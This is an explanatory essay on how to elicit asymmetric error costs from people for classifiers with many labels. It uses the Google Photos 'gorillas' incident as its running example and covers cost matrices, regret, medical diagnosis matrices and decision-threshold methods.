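# Eliciting asymmetric error costs from people for AI systems with many output categories

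## What error costs do and how many there are

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed list of categories, or labels. Some classifiers choose between two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", and others choose among thousands. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. Labeling a photo of a dog "cat" is trivial, but labeling a photo of a person "animal" can be a serious insult. To guard more carefully against the worse mistake, a system needs a measure of how bad each mistake is, called its error cost, and that measure has to come from people. Elicitation means getting it from them by asking questions or observing choices and turning the answers into numbers. The respondent is the person whose costs the numbers describe.

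### The Google Photos error

Google's Photos app, launched in May 2015, labelled pictures automatically so that users could search their collections without writing descriptions. On June 28, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), a web developer named Jacky Alciné saw that the app had filed photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorillas". Alciné complained on Twitter, and the Google executive Yonatan Zunger replied that this was "100% not OK". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Zunger had two longer-term fixes in mind, which were to improve recognition of dark-skinned faces and to take more care with certain words when labelling photos of people.

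The app made plenty of other mistakes. It had tagged dogs as horses, and Zunger said in ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) that it had labelled people of all races as dogs. An error count gives these mistakes the same weight as the gorilla label, which was much worse because of what the word has meant when people apply it to Black people.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) discusses the case in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A network that only reports probabilities, say 70 percent Norfolk terrier and 30 percent Norwich terrier, does no harm by being unsure. It only needs to be accurate and well calibrated, which means that labels it gives a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. But posting a label is an action with consequences, so the designer has to supply a loss function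 that assigns a cost to mistaking one category for another. Russell thinks it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimized a loss with the same cost for every error, so that calling a person a gorilla cost no more than confusing the two terriers.

Better costs are hard to write down because thousands of labels imply millions of costs, and Russell doubts that Google could have specified them all in advance even if it had tried. He would have the system keep track of its uncertainty about the costs, occasionally ask its designers which of two errors is worse, and leave some images unlabelled. The questions matter because, as Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed*, a machine that expects no further evidence about its objective can average over the possible objectives and treat the result as a definite objective. Uncertainty about costs therefore calls for a different kind of system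 only if someone can still answer its questions.

Russell's diagnosis is an inference, and he says the exact cause of the error is unclear. Some circumstantial evidence supports it. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes how Google built the photo search that preceded the app. The team began with about 2,000 labels and kept the 1,100 most precise. Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct, so this filter counted every error equally. Rosenberg also called the remaining errors reasonable because a person might make them, such as mistaking a donkey for a dog or a banana slug for a snake. He based that judgement on visual resemblance, not on the harm a confusion might cause.

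*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports a different explanation from two former Google employees. They said that the training collection held too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Both explanations may well be true, but they call for different fixes, because bad training data makes the probabilities inaccurate, and a table of costs can only partly make up for that.

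Google's lasting repair was to stop the app from using the gorilla label, which was blunter than anything Russell proposed. When the reporters searched a test collection of 44 images in 2023, Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had worked with the Photos team, had supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while", arguing that people seldom need it. This is a rough kind of elicited cost, a judgement by a few people about a few labels. It doesn't cover similar errors involving other labels. In Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, a Berlin lawyer reports that an iPhone had put pictures of Black people under "Animal".

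### From probabilities to a label

The running example is a photo-labelling service with 1,000 labels, close to the size of Google's list in 2013. The labels include "person", "dog", "jet ski", "hibiscus" and "kiss". For each photo, a trained network produces a probability for every label, and the service then attaches one label. Real photos contain several things and real products attach several labels, but using one label per photo makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

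An error type is an ordered pair of the label given and the true label. Calling a person a gorilla and calling a gorilla a person are therefore two error types, and they should have different costs. In the cost matrix C, the entry C(i,j) is the cost of giving label i when the true label is j. Costs are asymmetric when C(i,j) differs from C(j,i). Peter Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, defines the matrix the same way and notes that the error rate is the special case with 0 for every correct label and 1 for every wrong one. He also mentions a variant with an extra row for "unknown", which lets the system decline to answer at a known cost.

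Given the matrix and the probabilities, the choice of label follows from a rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, takes as the starting point of the field. Write P(j|x) for the probability that photo x truly belongs under label j. Then:

**choose the label i with the lowest sum over j of P(j|x)·C(i,j)**

The sum is the expected cost of label i, which is the average of its cost under each possible true label, weighted by how probable that true label is. When all errors cost the same, the rule picks the most probable label, but when costs are unequal it often picks a different one. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

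Three labels are enough to see it happen. The costs below are invented, in units where mistaking a gorilla for a dog costs 1.

| Label given | Truth: person | Truth: gorilla | Truth: dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| gorilla | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 40 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the network rates a dark, blurred photo at 80 percent gorilla, 15 percent dog and 5 percent person. The expected costs are:

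- "person": 0.05×0 + 0.80×2 + 0.15×2 = 1.90
- "gorilla": 0.05×100 + 0.80×0 + 0.15×1 = 5.15
- "dog": 0.05×40 + 0.80×1 + 0.15×0 = 2.80

The best label is "person", although it is the least probable of the three. A service that could leave the photo unlabelled would probably do so. If every error had a cost of 1, the expected costs would be 0.95, 0.20 and 0.85, and the service would label the photo "gorilla".

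The same table shows the limits of using costs to compensate for a badly trained network. Suppose the photo shows a person, but the network was trained on too few faces like this one and assigns a probability of 0.1 percent to person, 98.9 percent to gorilla and 1 percent to dog. The expected cost of "gorilla" falls to 0.11, against about 2.00 for "person", so the service labels the person a gorilla, which is the error that the cost of 100 was meant to prevent. If the former employees are right about the training data, a good cost matrix might have prevented errors on photos where the network was uncertain, but not on those where it was confidently wrong.

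Using one number per error type is a simplification. Turney lists several ways the cost of an error can depend on the case. For example, a missed fraud costs more when more money is at stake. The 2015 incident is another example, because labeling a photo of a Black person "gorilla" is a racist insult, while the same label on a photo of a white person is a silly mistake. Both are the same error type, so they share one entry in the matrix. Turney suggests splitting the label as a workaround, so that "sick" becomes "sick-and-young" and "sick-and-elderly". A photo service that did this would have to sort people by race, which would create other problems. It may be more practical to set the entry by its worst common case and accept some excess caution elsewhere.

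The rule also takes the costs as given, and so does most of the research that uses it. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 60 methods of active learning, in which a program selects the examples that people label for it. The traditional methods assign the same cost to every misclassification. For the methods that do weigh misclassification costs, the survey lists the costs as "predefined" in every entry but one. In the exception, by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the program queries an annotator for the cost of a given label on a given example. Most of this literature leaves it to the user to work out where a predefined matrix should come from.

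### What choices can reveal about costs

In much of elicitation, a respondent makes choices and the analyst uses the decision rule to infer costs that would explain them. It helps to know beforehand which features of the cost matrix affect choices, because no amount of observed behaviour can determine the others.

Elkan states two changes to the costs that don't affect which label is chosen. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes only the unit, for instance from dollars to cents. Adding the same constant to every entry changes only the baseline. The constant can also differ between columns. If you add a(j) to every cost in the column for true label j, the expected cost of every label i rises by the sum over j of P(j|x)·a(j). That sum doesn't depend on i, so the labels stay in the same order.

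This is why the table can have zeros on its diagonal. Suppose the correct label is worth 3 to users because it helps them find their gorilla photos. The gorilla column would then be 2, −3, 1 from top to bottom. Adding 3 to each entry gives 5, 0, 4 and leaves the decisions unchanged. A benefit from the right label is equivalent to an extra cost on every wrong one, so it is enough to ask respondents how much worse a wrong label is than the right one.

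A full matrix for K labels has K² entries. The column shifts remove K of them, leaving K(K−1), one per error type, and the choice of unit removes one more. That leaves K(K−1)−1 free numbers, which is 1 for two labels, 5 for three and 998,999 for a thousand. The two-label count agrees with Elkan, who finds that a two-label matrix has one degree of freedom for decisions, a threshold on the probability. Elkan counts two degrees of freedom in the matrix itself and attributes the difference to the decision policy being a nonlinear function of the costs. The column shift explains the difference more simply.

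Even these numbers may not all be recoverable from a respondent's choices. If label A costs at least as much as label B whatever the truth, a sensible respondent never needs to choose A. Elkan calls this dominance and credits Margineantu with observing that some labels can drop out this way. The respondent's choices then set only a lower limit on A's costs. For example, if a respondent would never let a machine print a certain word under a photo, whatever the evidence, their choices show that the cost of that label is high but not how high.

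Column shifts don't change which decision is best, but they can distort comparisons of total cost, as Elkan's example of a faulty matrix shows. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank's cash the same whoever the applicant was, so both refusal entries must be equal. Subtracting 1 from the two entries for good applicants makes every refusal cost 0 and a repaid loan cost −1, which is a profit. This leaves every lending decision unchanged but affects the totals. Elkan compares four customers, one for each cell of the table, with four who all borrow and repay. The bank's assets differ by 8 between the two scenarios, but the original matrix gives a difference of 6.

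Respondents to the photo service can therefore judge errors on photos of people against one baseline and errors on photos of dogs against another, and the labels will still come out right. Using different units, however, can make the labels wrong. Someone who rates a mislabelled person "10 out of 10 for photos of people" and a mislabelled dog "10 out of 10 for photos of animals" has used two scales, but the decision rule adds the ratings as though they were on one. Any elicitation method has to put the columns in a common unit at some point.

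### Counting the error types

An error pairs the label the system gives with a different true label, so K labels produce K(K−1) types of error, and this number grows roughly with the square of K. The last column below assumes that a respondent spends ten seconds on each type, which is fast.

| Labels | Error types | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 2,775 hours |
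| 1,100 (Google's 2013 list) | 1,208,900 | 3,358 hours |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 277,750 hours |

No single person will rate every type of error among 1,000 labels, but a company could easily pay for it. Seventy people could rate each type once in a 40-hour week. At $15 an hour, their wages would come to about $42,000, and five independent ratings of each type would cost a little over $200,000. That is modest for a service on the scale of Google Photos, where, by Google's count, nearly half a billion people search their pictures every month. An error that affected one in a million of those users would still reach about 500 people a month. With 10,000 labels, rating each type once would take more than 130 years of full-time work, so a designer would have to ask about a sample and estimate the rest.

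Russell is right that there are millions of costs, but for a list of this size, the bigger obstacle is that people's answers may not mean anything. Hardly anyone has a view on the cost of labeling a turtle "jet ski" before being asked, and a number given in ten seconds may depend more on the previous question or the layout of the form than on any settled preference. The costs that matter most are also difficult to elicit because they are rare, can be hundreds of times larger than the ordinary ones, and depend on who is in the picture and who is looking at it.

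The high-cost entries seem to cluster. Zunger's idea of words to be careful about in photos of people concerns only the column of the matrix where the truth is "person". That column has 999 entries, a tenth of one percent of the total, and at ten seconds each a respondent could rate them all in under three hours. Other columns surely contain bad errors too, for example if the list includes both "medicine" and "sweets", and nobody can be certain of having found them all without looking.

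### Regret as the test

Most entries in an elicited cost matrix will be wrong, if only slightly. These errors matter only if they change the labels the system assigns. Regret measures the effect of those changes as the extra expected cost of acting on the estimated costs instead of the true ones.

Let i* be the label that the decision rule picks for photo x with the true matrix C, and let î be the label it picks with the estimated matrix. Then:

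**regret(x) = sum over j of P(j|x)·[C(î,j) − C(i*,j)]**

Both terms use the true costs, so the estimate affects regret only through the label it leads to. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the labels agree. Averaged over the photos the service receives, it is the difference between two expected misclassification costs of the kind that Herde and colleagues define for a whole classifier. Column shifts don't change regret, but a change of unit rescales it, so a regret figure needs a stated unit, such as the cost of one gorilla–dog mix-up in the table above.

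In the blurred photo example, the true cost of calling a person a gorilla is 100. An estimate of 1,000 is wrong by 900, but "person" remains the best label and the regret is zero. An estimate of 30 is wrong by only 70, but it lowers the expected cost of "gorilla" to 1.65, below the 1.90 for "person". The service then prints "gorilla", whose true expected cost is 5.15, so the regret is 5.15 − 1.90 = 3.25. For this photo, any estimate above 35 leads to the same label as the true cost.

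Ranking the errors correctly is not enough either. If respondents rate each error from 1 to 7 and the service uses the ratings as costs, the two errors that cost 100 and 40 both get a 7, while the small costs stay the same. The expected cost is then 0.50 for "gorilla", 1.15 for "dog" and 1.90 for "person". The service prints the insult because "gorilla" has the lowest expected cost, even though no two errors have switched order.

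Overestimates lead to worse answers on other photos. When the network assigns 99 percent to "gorilla" and 1 percent to "person", "gorilla" has the lowest expected cost under the true costs, at 1.00, compared with 1.39 for "dog" and 1.98 for "person". The estimate of 1,000 raises the figure for "gorilla" to 10, so the service answers "dog", with a regret of 0.39. Whether overestimating or underestimating is worse therefore depends on how many photos of each kind the service receives.

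If no entry of the estimated matrix is off by more than ε, then no expected cost is off by more than ε, because an expected cost is a weighted average of entries. The estimate can understate the chosen label's expected cost by at most ε and overstate the best label's by at most ε, so the regret on any photo is at most 2ε. When costs are in the hundreds, nobody will elicit every entry accurately enough for this bound to be reassuring. However, an error in C(i,j) counts only in proportion to P(j|x), and only on photos where i is the chosen label or the best one. If the network gives turtles a negligible probability on every photo it might label "jet ski", the entry for labeling a turtle "jet ski" can be badly wrong with almost no effect on regret. A large entry still matters at small probabilities, since a 1 percent chance of a 100-point mistake adds as much to the expected cost as a certain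 1-point mistake.

Regret is limited as a test because computing it requires the true costs, which nobody knows for real people. In a simulation, the researcher invents a respondent with known costs and can compute regret exactly. With real people, the usual substitute is to hold back some of their answers and check whether the estimated costs predict them. This check can detect noise but not a bias that runs through all of a person's answers, because the held-back answers share that bias.

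## Asking experts to fill in the costs directly

The simplest way to elicit a cost matrix is to ask experts to write a number in every cell of an empty table. Some of the clearest examples come from medicine, because lists of diagnoses can be short and doctors already weigh one mistake against another.

### Seven skin diagnoses

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues had three dermatologists fill in such a table for a program that diagnoses skin lesions from close-up images. The program chooses among seven diagnoses: melanoma (the deadliest skin cancer), basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer), actinic keratosis (a precancerous condition), and four benign conditions, including ordinary moles. The table has 49 cells, 7 for correct diagnoses and 42 for types of error. The dermatologists, who were all co-authors,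 chose the numbers by consensus.

The team first trained an ordinary network on 10,015 images to give a probability for each diagnosis. A second network took those probabilities, together with features of the image, and learned by trial and error. It picked a diagnosis, received the reward that the table listed for that diagnosis and the true one, and adjusted its estimate of the reward for each choice. For a single image, picking the diagnosis with the highest estimated reward is equivalent to picking the one with the lowest expected cost, if rewards are treated as negative costs.

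On 1,511 test images, the program recognised 136 of 171 melanomas (79.5 percent), up from 105 (61.4 percent). The first network had mistaken most of the extra ones for moles. Average accuracy also rose slightly, from 77.8 to 79.2 percent, but that figure gives each of the seven diagnoses equal weight, however rare it is. The total number of misclassified images rose from 298 to 333. A useful cost matrix can easily have this effect, since it can add many mild errors while preventing a smaller number of terrible ones.

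The gains seem to come more from the experts' numbers than from the learning method. Barata and colleagues asked 12 more dermatologists for reward tables and for probability thresholds, such as how likely cancer must be before they would cut a lesion out. Ten gave complete answers. In the simplest test, the program could only remove a lesion or dismiss it. When it went by the more probable category, it removed 68.4 percent of melanomas. It removed 82.5 percent on average with the experts' rewards and 85.4 percent when the team simply applied the experts' thresholds to the first network's probabilities. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Thresholds are also more practical because a new reward table requires retraining the second network.

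A consensus table doesn't show how much the people who made it disagreed, but the tables from the ten later experts give some idea. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 82.5 percent runs from 75.7 to 89.3. If the interval reflects the spread between experts, as its width suggests, two experts picked at random would typically differ by about ten percentage points in the share of melanomas their tables caused the program to remove. For the more complicated tests, the team used the median of the ten answers.

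One of those tests involved 524 patients with 7,375 lesions, of which 55 were early melanomas. In this test the program could also treat a lesion locally or monitor it, and the experts set only a moderate penalty for monitoring a melanoma because most melanomas found this way grow slowly. Acting on the most probable diagnosis would have removed 5 of the 55 melanomas. The reward-trained program removed 34 and monitored another 11, but it also monitored 3,045 benign lesions. It removed more than three benign lesions from each of 23 patients, up from 2 patients. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how patients feel about repeat visits and needless scars. All the respondents were doctors, which Barata and colleagues list as a limitation.

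The table also affected doctors who used the program. In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed 68.0 percent of images correctly on their own, 75.3 percent when shown the first network's probabilities and 79.9 percent when shown the reward-trained program's output. For melanoma the figures were 62.4, 69.4 and 83.9 percent. Melanomas made up two of every ten images in that study but fewer than one in a hundred lesions in the monitoring test, so a program that leans towards diagnosing melanoma will look more accurate in the study than in the test.

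Barata and colleagues also tried altering the original table and got similar or worse results. This fits the earlier point that many entries can be wrong without changing a label. But "worse" presumably refers to diagnostic performance, which doesn't show whether the altered numbers were further from the dermatologists' real preferences.

### Twenty-seven heart diagnoses

A larger matrix comes from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an annual competition for programs that interpret medical signals. The 2020 task was to find heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, by Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, describes a scoring matrix that gives full credit for a correct diagnosis and partial credit for a wrong one that would lead to similar treatment or a similar outcome. The organisers' cardiologists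 decided how much partial credit to give. Subtracting each entry from 1 turns the rewards into costs.

The organisers reduced the number of error costs before the cardiologists assigned any. Their data contained 111 diagnoses, which would have meant 12,210 types of error. They scored only the 27 diagnoses that were relatively common, clinically interesting and recognisable from an ECG, which cut the number to 702. They also treated three pairs of similar diagnoses as identical, leaving 24 groups. The printed matrix is symmetric, so the cardiologists had at most 276 pairs to judge.

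Even 276 probably overstates the number of separate judgements. The entries look as though someone placed every diagnosis on a single scale of severity and gave less credit the further apart two diagnoses were. A wrong diagnosis can earn at most 0.5. That credit falls by 0.3 for confusing a normal rhythm with atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes) and by 0.1 for confusing atrial fibrillation with abnormal Q waves (a possible trace of an old heart attack). It falls by 0.4, exactly the sum of the two, for confusing a normal rhythm with abnormal Q waves. If the whole matrix works this way, 24 positions on a line and a rule for converting distance into credit would reproduce it.

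The symmetry is a serious weakness when the goal is to capture asymmetric costs. Calling atrial fibrillation normal earns 0.2, and so does calling a normal rhythm atrial fibrillation, although the first mistake can leave a patient untreated and the second will more likely lead to an unnecessary test. Both mistakes have a cost of 0.8, so a program choosing between these two answers would pick the more probable one, as it would if all errors had the same cost.

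The range of costs is narrow as well. Partial credit runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so costs run from 0.5 to 0.9. The worst confusion therefore has only 1.8 times the cost of the mildest, compared with a hundred times in the invented photo example. *ECG-Mamba*, which uses the score to evaluate a newer program, correctly says that the score penalises clinically dangerous mistakes more heavily, but it does so by less than a factor of two.

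In *New Challenge scoring function* (PhysioNet Challenge, 2020), the organisers told entrants that they did not claim the exact weights were "optimal". They welcomed feedback but said they would change the function only if it had a bug. Perez Alday and colleagues call the matrix "just one example" and expect the right one to vary with an institution's resources, patients and preferences. They don't report how many cardiologists took part or how far the cardiologists agreed. Their matrix determined the ranking in a contest with 217 teams, but they publish no ranking by plain accuracy, so it isn't clear how much the weights changed the order.

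The next year's competition reused the method. *Will Two Do?*, by Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, reports that the cardiologists chose 30 of 133 diagnoses to score, up from 27 of 111 the year before, and again set the credit for each confusion. *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, also by Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, reports that 68 teams submitted 1,056 algorithms under this metric.

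Shortening the list this way is reasonable for a contest but would be risky for the photo service. Keeping only the common labels would probably drop "gorilla", which rarely applies to anyone's photos but is involved in one of the worst errors.

### Matrices that nobody was asked about

Many published cost matrices involve no elicitation. Zhuang, Chen and Chang (2020) built the one in *CS-AF* for a program that sorts skin lesions into eight classes. They consulted the medical literature, ranked the classes from most to least severe and numbered them 1 to 8. They calculated the cost of each mistake by dividing the number of the diagnosis given by the number of the true one and squaring the result. Calling a melanoma (1) a benign keratosis (8) therefore cost 64, and the reverse mistake cost 1/64.

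That is a ratio of 4,096 to 1. Zhuang and colleagues then rescaled the errors to run from 16 to 200, so that every error would cost more than any correct answer, and this reduced the ratio to 12.5 to 1. Adding a constant only to the errors can change decisions, unlike adding one to a whole column, and nothing in the literature on skin disease supports choosing 12.5 over 4,096 or any other ratio.

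A dermatologist might have questioned why the ranking places ordinary moles above actinic keratosis in severity, since moles are benign and actinic keratosis is precancerous. The formula assigns a cost of about 18 to calling an actinic keratosis a mole and about 20 to calling a mole an actinic keratosis, so missing the precancerous condition has the lower cost. Some moles develop into melanoma, which may explain the order, but the experts in Barata's study considered dismissal the best management for a mole and local treatment the best for actinic keratosis.

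Zhuang and colleagues also ran their system with the order of severity reversed, so that missing a melanoma became one of the least costly errors. The system adapted to each matrix and achieved the lowest total cost as measured by that matrix. The reversed matrix also produced the best overall accuracy, so neither total cost nor accuracy could have shown that one of the matrices was medically backwards. The researchers offered both matrices only as examples for their experiment and suggested that others use their own expert knowledge.

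Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, take the costs from the data instead. They note that in many real problems experts don't supply the costs, and that tuning every cost becomes intractable as the number of classes grows. Their default cost for mistaking class A for class B is the number of examples in both classes divided by the number in A, so errors on rare classes get the highest costs. This is a sensible way to stop a program from ignoring rare classes, but the rarity of a class is a poor measure of how much harm an error would do.

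Zhuang's image collection contains 12,875 moles, 4,522 melanomas and 239 dermatofibromas, which are harmless growths. Kopanja's formula would assign a cost of about 55 to calling a dermatofibroma a mole and about 3.8 to calling a melanoma a mole, so the harmless mistake would count fourteen times as much as the potentially fatal one.

### Severity grades and single criteria

People who need costs for more errors than fit in a table usually stop asking about pairs of labels. One alternative is to sort errors into a few grades of severity and give each grade a weight. The 2022 PhysioNet competition did something similar for heart murmurs. According to *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, programs had to answer "present", "absent" or "unknown", and the score gave those true labels weights of 5, 1 and 3, respectively. Three labels have six error types, but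 this scheme needs only three numbers because the cost of an error depends only on the true label. A program that misses a murmur loses 5 points whether it answers "absent", which could send a patient home, or "unknown", which could prompt a second look.

Translation assessors apply grades on a much larger scale. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations, annotators mark each error in a text and grade it, typically as minor, major or critical. Each grade has a fixed weight, and the weighted errors add up to a score. Nobody could list every mistake a translator might make, let alone assign each one a weight, but annotators only have to grade the mistakes they find. They also see the context, so they can grade a wrong digit in a drug dose differently from a wrong digit in a page number. A single entry in a cost matrix for that kind of error would give both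 the same cost.

The photo service could copy this by having people grade a sample of its actual mistakes, but the sample would contain mostly common ones. An error that turns up once in a million photos would probably be missing from a sample of ten thousand, however bad it was.

For HealthBench, a test of AI health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, covering things like facts an answer should include or jargon it should avoid (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Each criterion has a weight that determines how much it counts. HealthBench doesn't use a list of errors, and there is no matrix to fill in because an answer to a medical question has no fixed set of labels. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, or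 about 185 criteria per physician.

With that many judgements, checking each one with several people becomes expensive. HealthBench has a smaller set of 34 criteria for critical behaviour, such as recognising an emergency, that multiple physicians validated. These are general enough to apply to 3,671 of the conversations, almost three-quarters of the test. A photo service could similarly adopt a rule against animal labels on people, which would cover hundreds of error types.

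According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI checked the grading and found that the language model GPT-4.1, which marks the answers, agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. That check covers whether an answer meets the criteria, not whether doctors agree on how much each criterion should count. A heavily weighted criterion in a conversation about sleep also may not matter as much as an equally weighted one in a conversation about chest pain. The same problem of units arises when respondents rate each column of a cost matrix on its own scale.

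The 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, puts more work into each example. Three or more physicians write and adjudicate the scoring criteria over three phases, and the test uses examples selected for quality and difficulty. Like the ECG matrix, both HealthBench tests rank systems, and they change what a system does only if its developers use the scores to train it or to choose between versions of it.

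In these cases, experts filled in complete matrices for 7 and 27 labels, with several shortcuts for the larger one. The bigger efforts collected tens of thousands of judgements from people, but these were about separate criteria or individual mistakes. None of these cases comes near the photo service's 999,000 error types.

### What errors lose by sharing a grade

Grades save work by giving many errors the same cost, but the more the true costs of those errors differ, the less accurate the shared cost is. Suppose the photo service puts every non-human label on a photo of a person into one grade, "serious", with a weight of 10. The grade includes "gorilla", whose true cost is 100 in the invented units used earlier, and "statue", whose true cost is 1. Leaving a photo unlabelled costs 0.5.

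Assume for simplicity that the label under consideration is either correct, at no cost, or the photo shows a person. The service should then attach the label only if the probability of a person, multiplied by the cost of the error, is below 0.5. This gives a cutoff for each label:

| Label | True cost | Cutoff with the true cost | Cutoff with the shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorilla | 100 | 0.5 percent | 5 percent |
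| statue | 1 | 50 percent | 5 percent |

The shared weight is ten times too low for the insult and ten times too high for the harmless mistake. If the network rates a photo 96 percent gorilla and 4 percent person, the service prints "gorilla" at a true expected cost of 4. Leaving the photo unlabelled would have cost 0.5, so the regret is 3.5. If the network's probabilities are well calibrated, a thousand such photos will include about 40 people whom the service labels gorillas. With the true cost, it would have labelled none of them.

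Raising the weight of the grade to 100 fixes this but makes the system withhold the statue label when it should apply it. A photo rated 96 percent statue and 4 percent person would now go unlabelled at a cost of 0.5, although the label has a true expected cost of only 0.04, so the regret is 0.46. With eight such statue photos for every such gorilla photo, total regret is lower if the weight stays at 10. People probably photograph statues far more often than gorillas, so a designer who tuned the weight to minimise total regret would choose 10 and the system would still produce the insulting labels.

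More grades would help if their weights were far enough apart. If the weights are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and respondents put each error in the grade whose weight is closest by ratio, no cost within that range is wrong by more than a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. "Gorilla" and "statue" would then be two grades apart, a hundredfold difference that the murmur weights of 5, 3 and 1 can't represent. But wide spacing makes the question harder, because respondents have to judge whether one error is ten times or a hundred times as bad as another, when many may only be sure that it is worse.

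## Reading costs from decision thresholds

People who can't say whether one error is ten or a hundred times as bad as another can often say what they would do when they risk making either one. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis but can't confirm it still has to decide whether to treat. The doctor will hold off if the disease is very unlikely and treat if it is very likely. At some probability in between, called the threshold probability, the two options look equally good to the doctor. This threshold shows how the doctor weighs a needless treatment against a missed case.

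### The threshold formula

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the formula in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation with four utilities, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who does or doesn't have the disease. Only two differences between them matter. Let C_FN, the cost of a false negative, be how much worse off a sick patient is without treatment than with it. Let C_FP, the cost of a false positive, be how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP and not treating has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Comparing the two gives the rule:

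**treat when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

At the threshold the two expected costs are equal, so anyone who knows the threshold can work backwards to the ratio of the costs:

**C_FN / C_FP = (1 − p) / p**

This ratio is the only free number in a two-label cost matrix. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5 percent would imply a ratio of 19, and a threshold of 1 percent a ratio of 99.

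The ratio is very sensitive to the answer when the threshold is low. Raising the threshold from 50 to 51 percent lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.96, but raising it from 1 to 2 percent lowers the ratio from 99 to 49. If a respondent rounds to the nearest whole percent, an answer of "1 percent" could stand for any ratio between about 66 and 199. The method is therefore least precise for the worst errors, which have the lowest thresholds.

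A threshold also depends on what else the respondent could do. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's second paper on the subject, adds the option of ordering a test and replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should do nothing below the "testing" threshold, test between the two thresholds, and treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study of tuberculosis in South Africa in which the threshold for treating a stable hospital patient was about 80 percent when no test was available. With a rapid test, the testing threshold was 8 percent and the test-treatment threshold was 97 percent. If respondents assume, without saying so, that they could test first or ask a colleague to look at the photo, applying the simple formula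 to their answers will give the wrong costs.

### What clinicians and patients answer

In *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 214 hospital physicians about a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Guidelines recommend it for "high-risk" patients without specifying how high the risk must be. The physicians' median threshold for high risk was a 5 percent probability of a clot, with a range from 1 to 10 percent. The median number of patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot was 50. Since the drug prevents about 37 percent of clots, that corresponds to a clot risk of 5.4 percent.

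The two medians agree almost perfectly, but the correlation between a physician's two thresholds was −0.05, so one answer didn't help predict the other. The physicians' prescriptions implied a threshold of 0.55 percent, a tenth of the stated one. That was the predicted risk at which half the patients received the drug, among those whose doctors used a risk calculator. Neither the stated threshold nor the implied one measures preferences cleanly. The survey asked what "high-risk" means, which isn't quite the point of indifference, and the calculator flagged patients above 0.75 percent, which probably influenced what doctors prescribed.

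A threshold of 5 percent gives a ratio of 19, but this doesn't mean a clot is 19 times as bad as a course of the drug, because the drug often fails to prevent the clot. When the "disease" is an event that treatment might prevent, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the harm of the event, then dividing the result by the share of events that treatment prevents. By this formula, a threshold of 5 percent means that one clot is as bad as 54 courses of the drug, and a threshold of 0.55 percent means that it is as bad as 491.

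There is a similar gap for tuberculosis. De Rooij and colleagues found that most clinicians say they would not treat below a probability of 20 to 50 percent, but the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment is 2 to 3 percent. The cost ratio is therefore between 1 and 4 using the stated thresholds and between 32 and 49 using the calculated ones. In a survey of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the median stated threshold was 25 percent, but the workers' own estimates of the separate harms implied a threshold of 2.9 percent. The workers seem to know roughly what the harms are but to combine them differently from the formula.

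One possible reason is that doctors mind causing a death more than failing to prevent one. In a smaller study of 28 clinicians in Rwanda, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8 to 11.9 percent when the calculation included financial cost and regret. Whether regret belongs in the calculation depends on whose costs the system is supposed to follow. An employee setting a threshold for the photo service might also be thinking about getting blamed, not just about the people in the photos.

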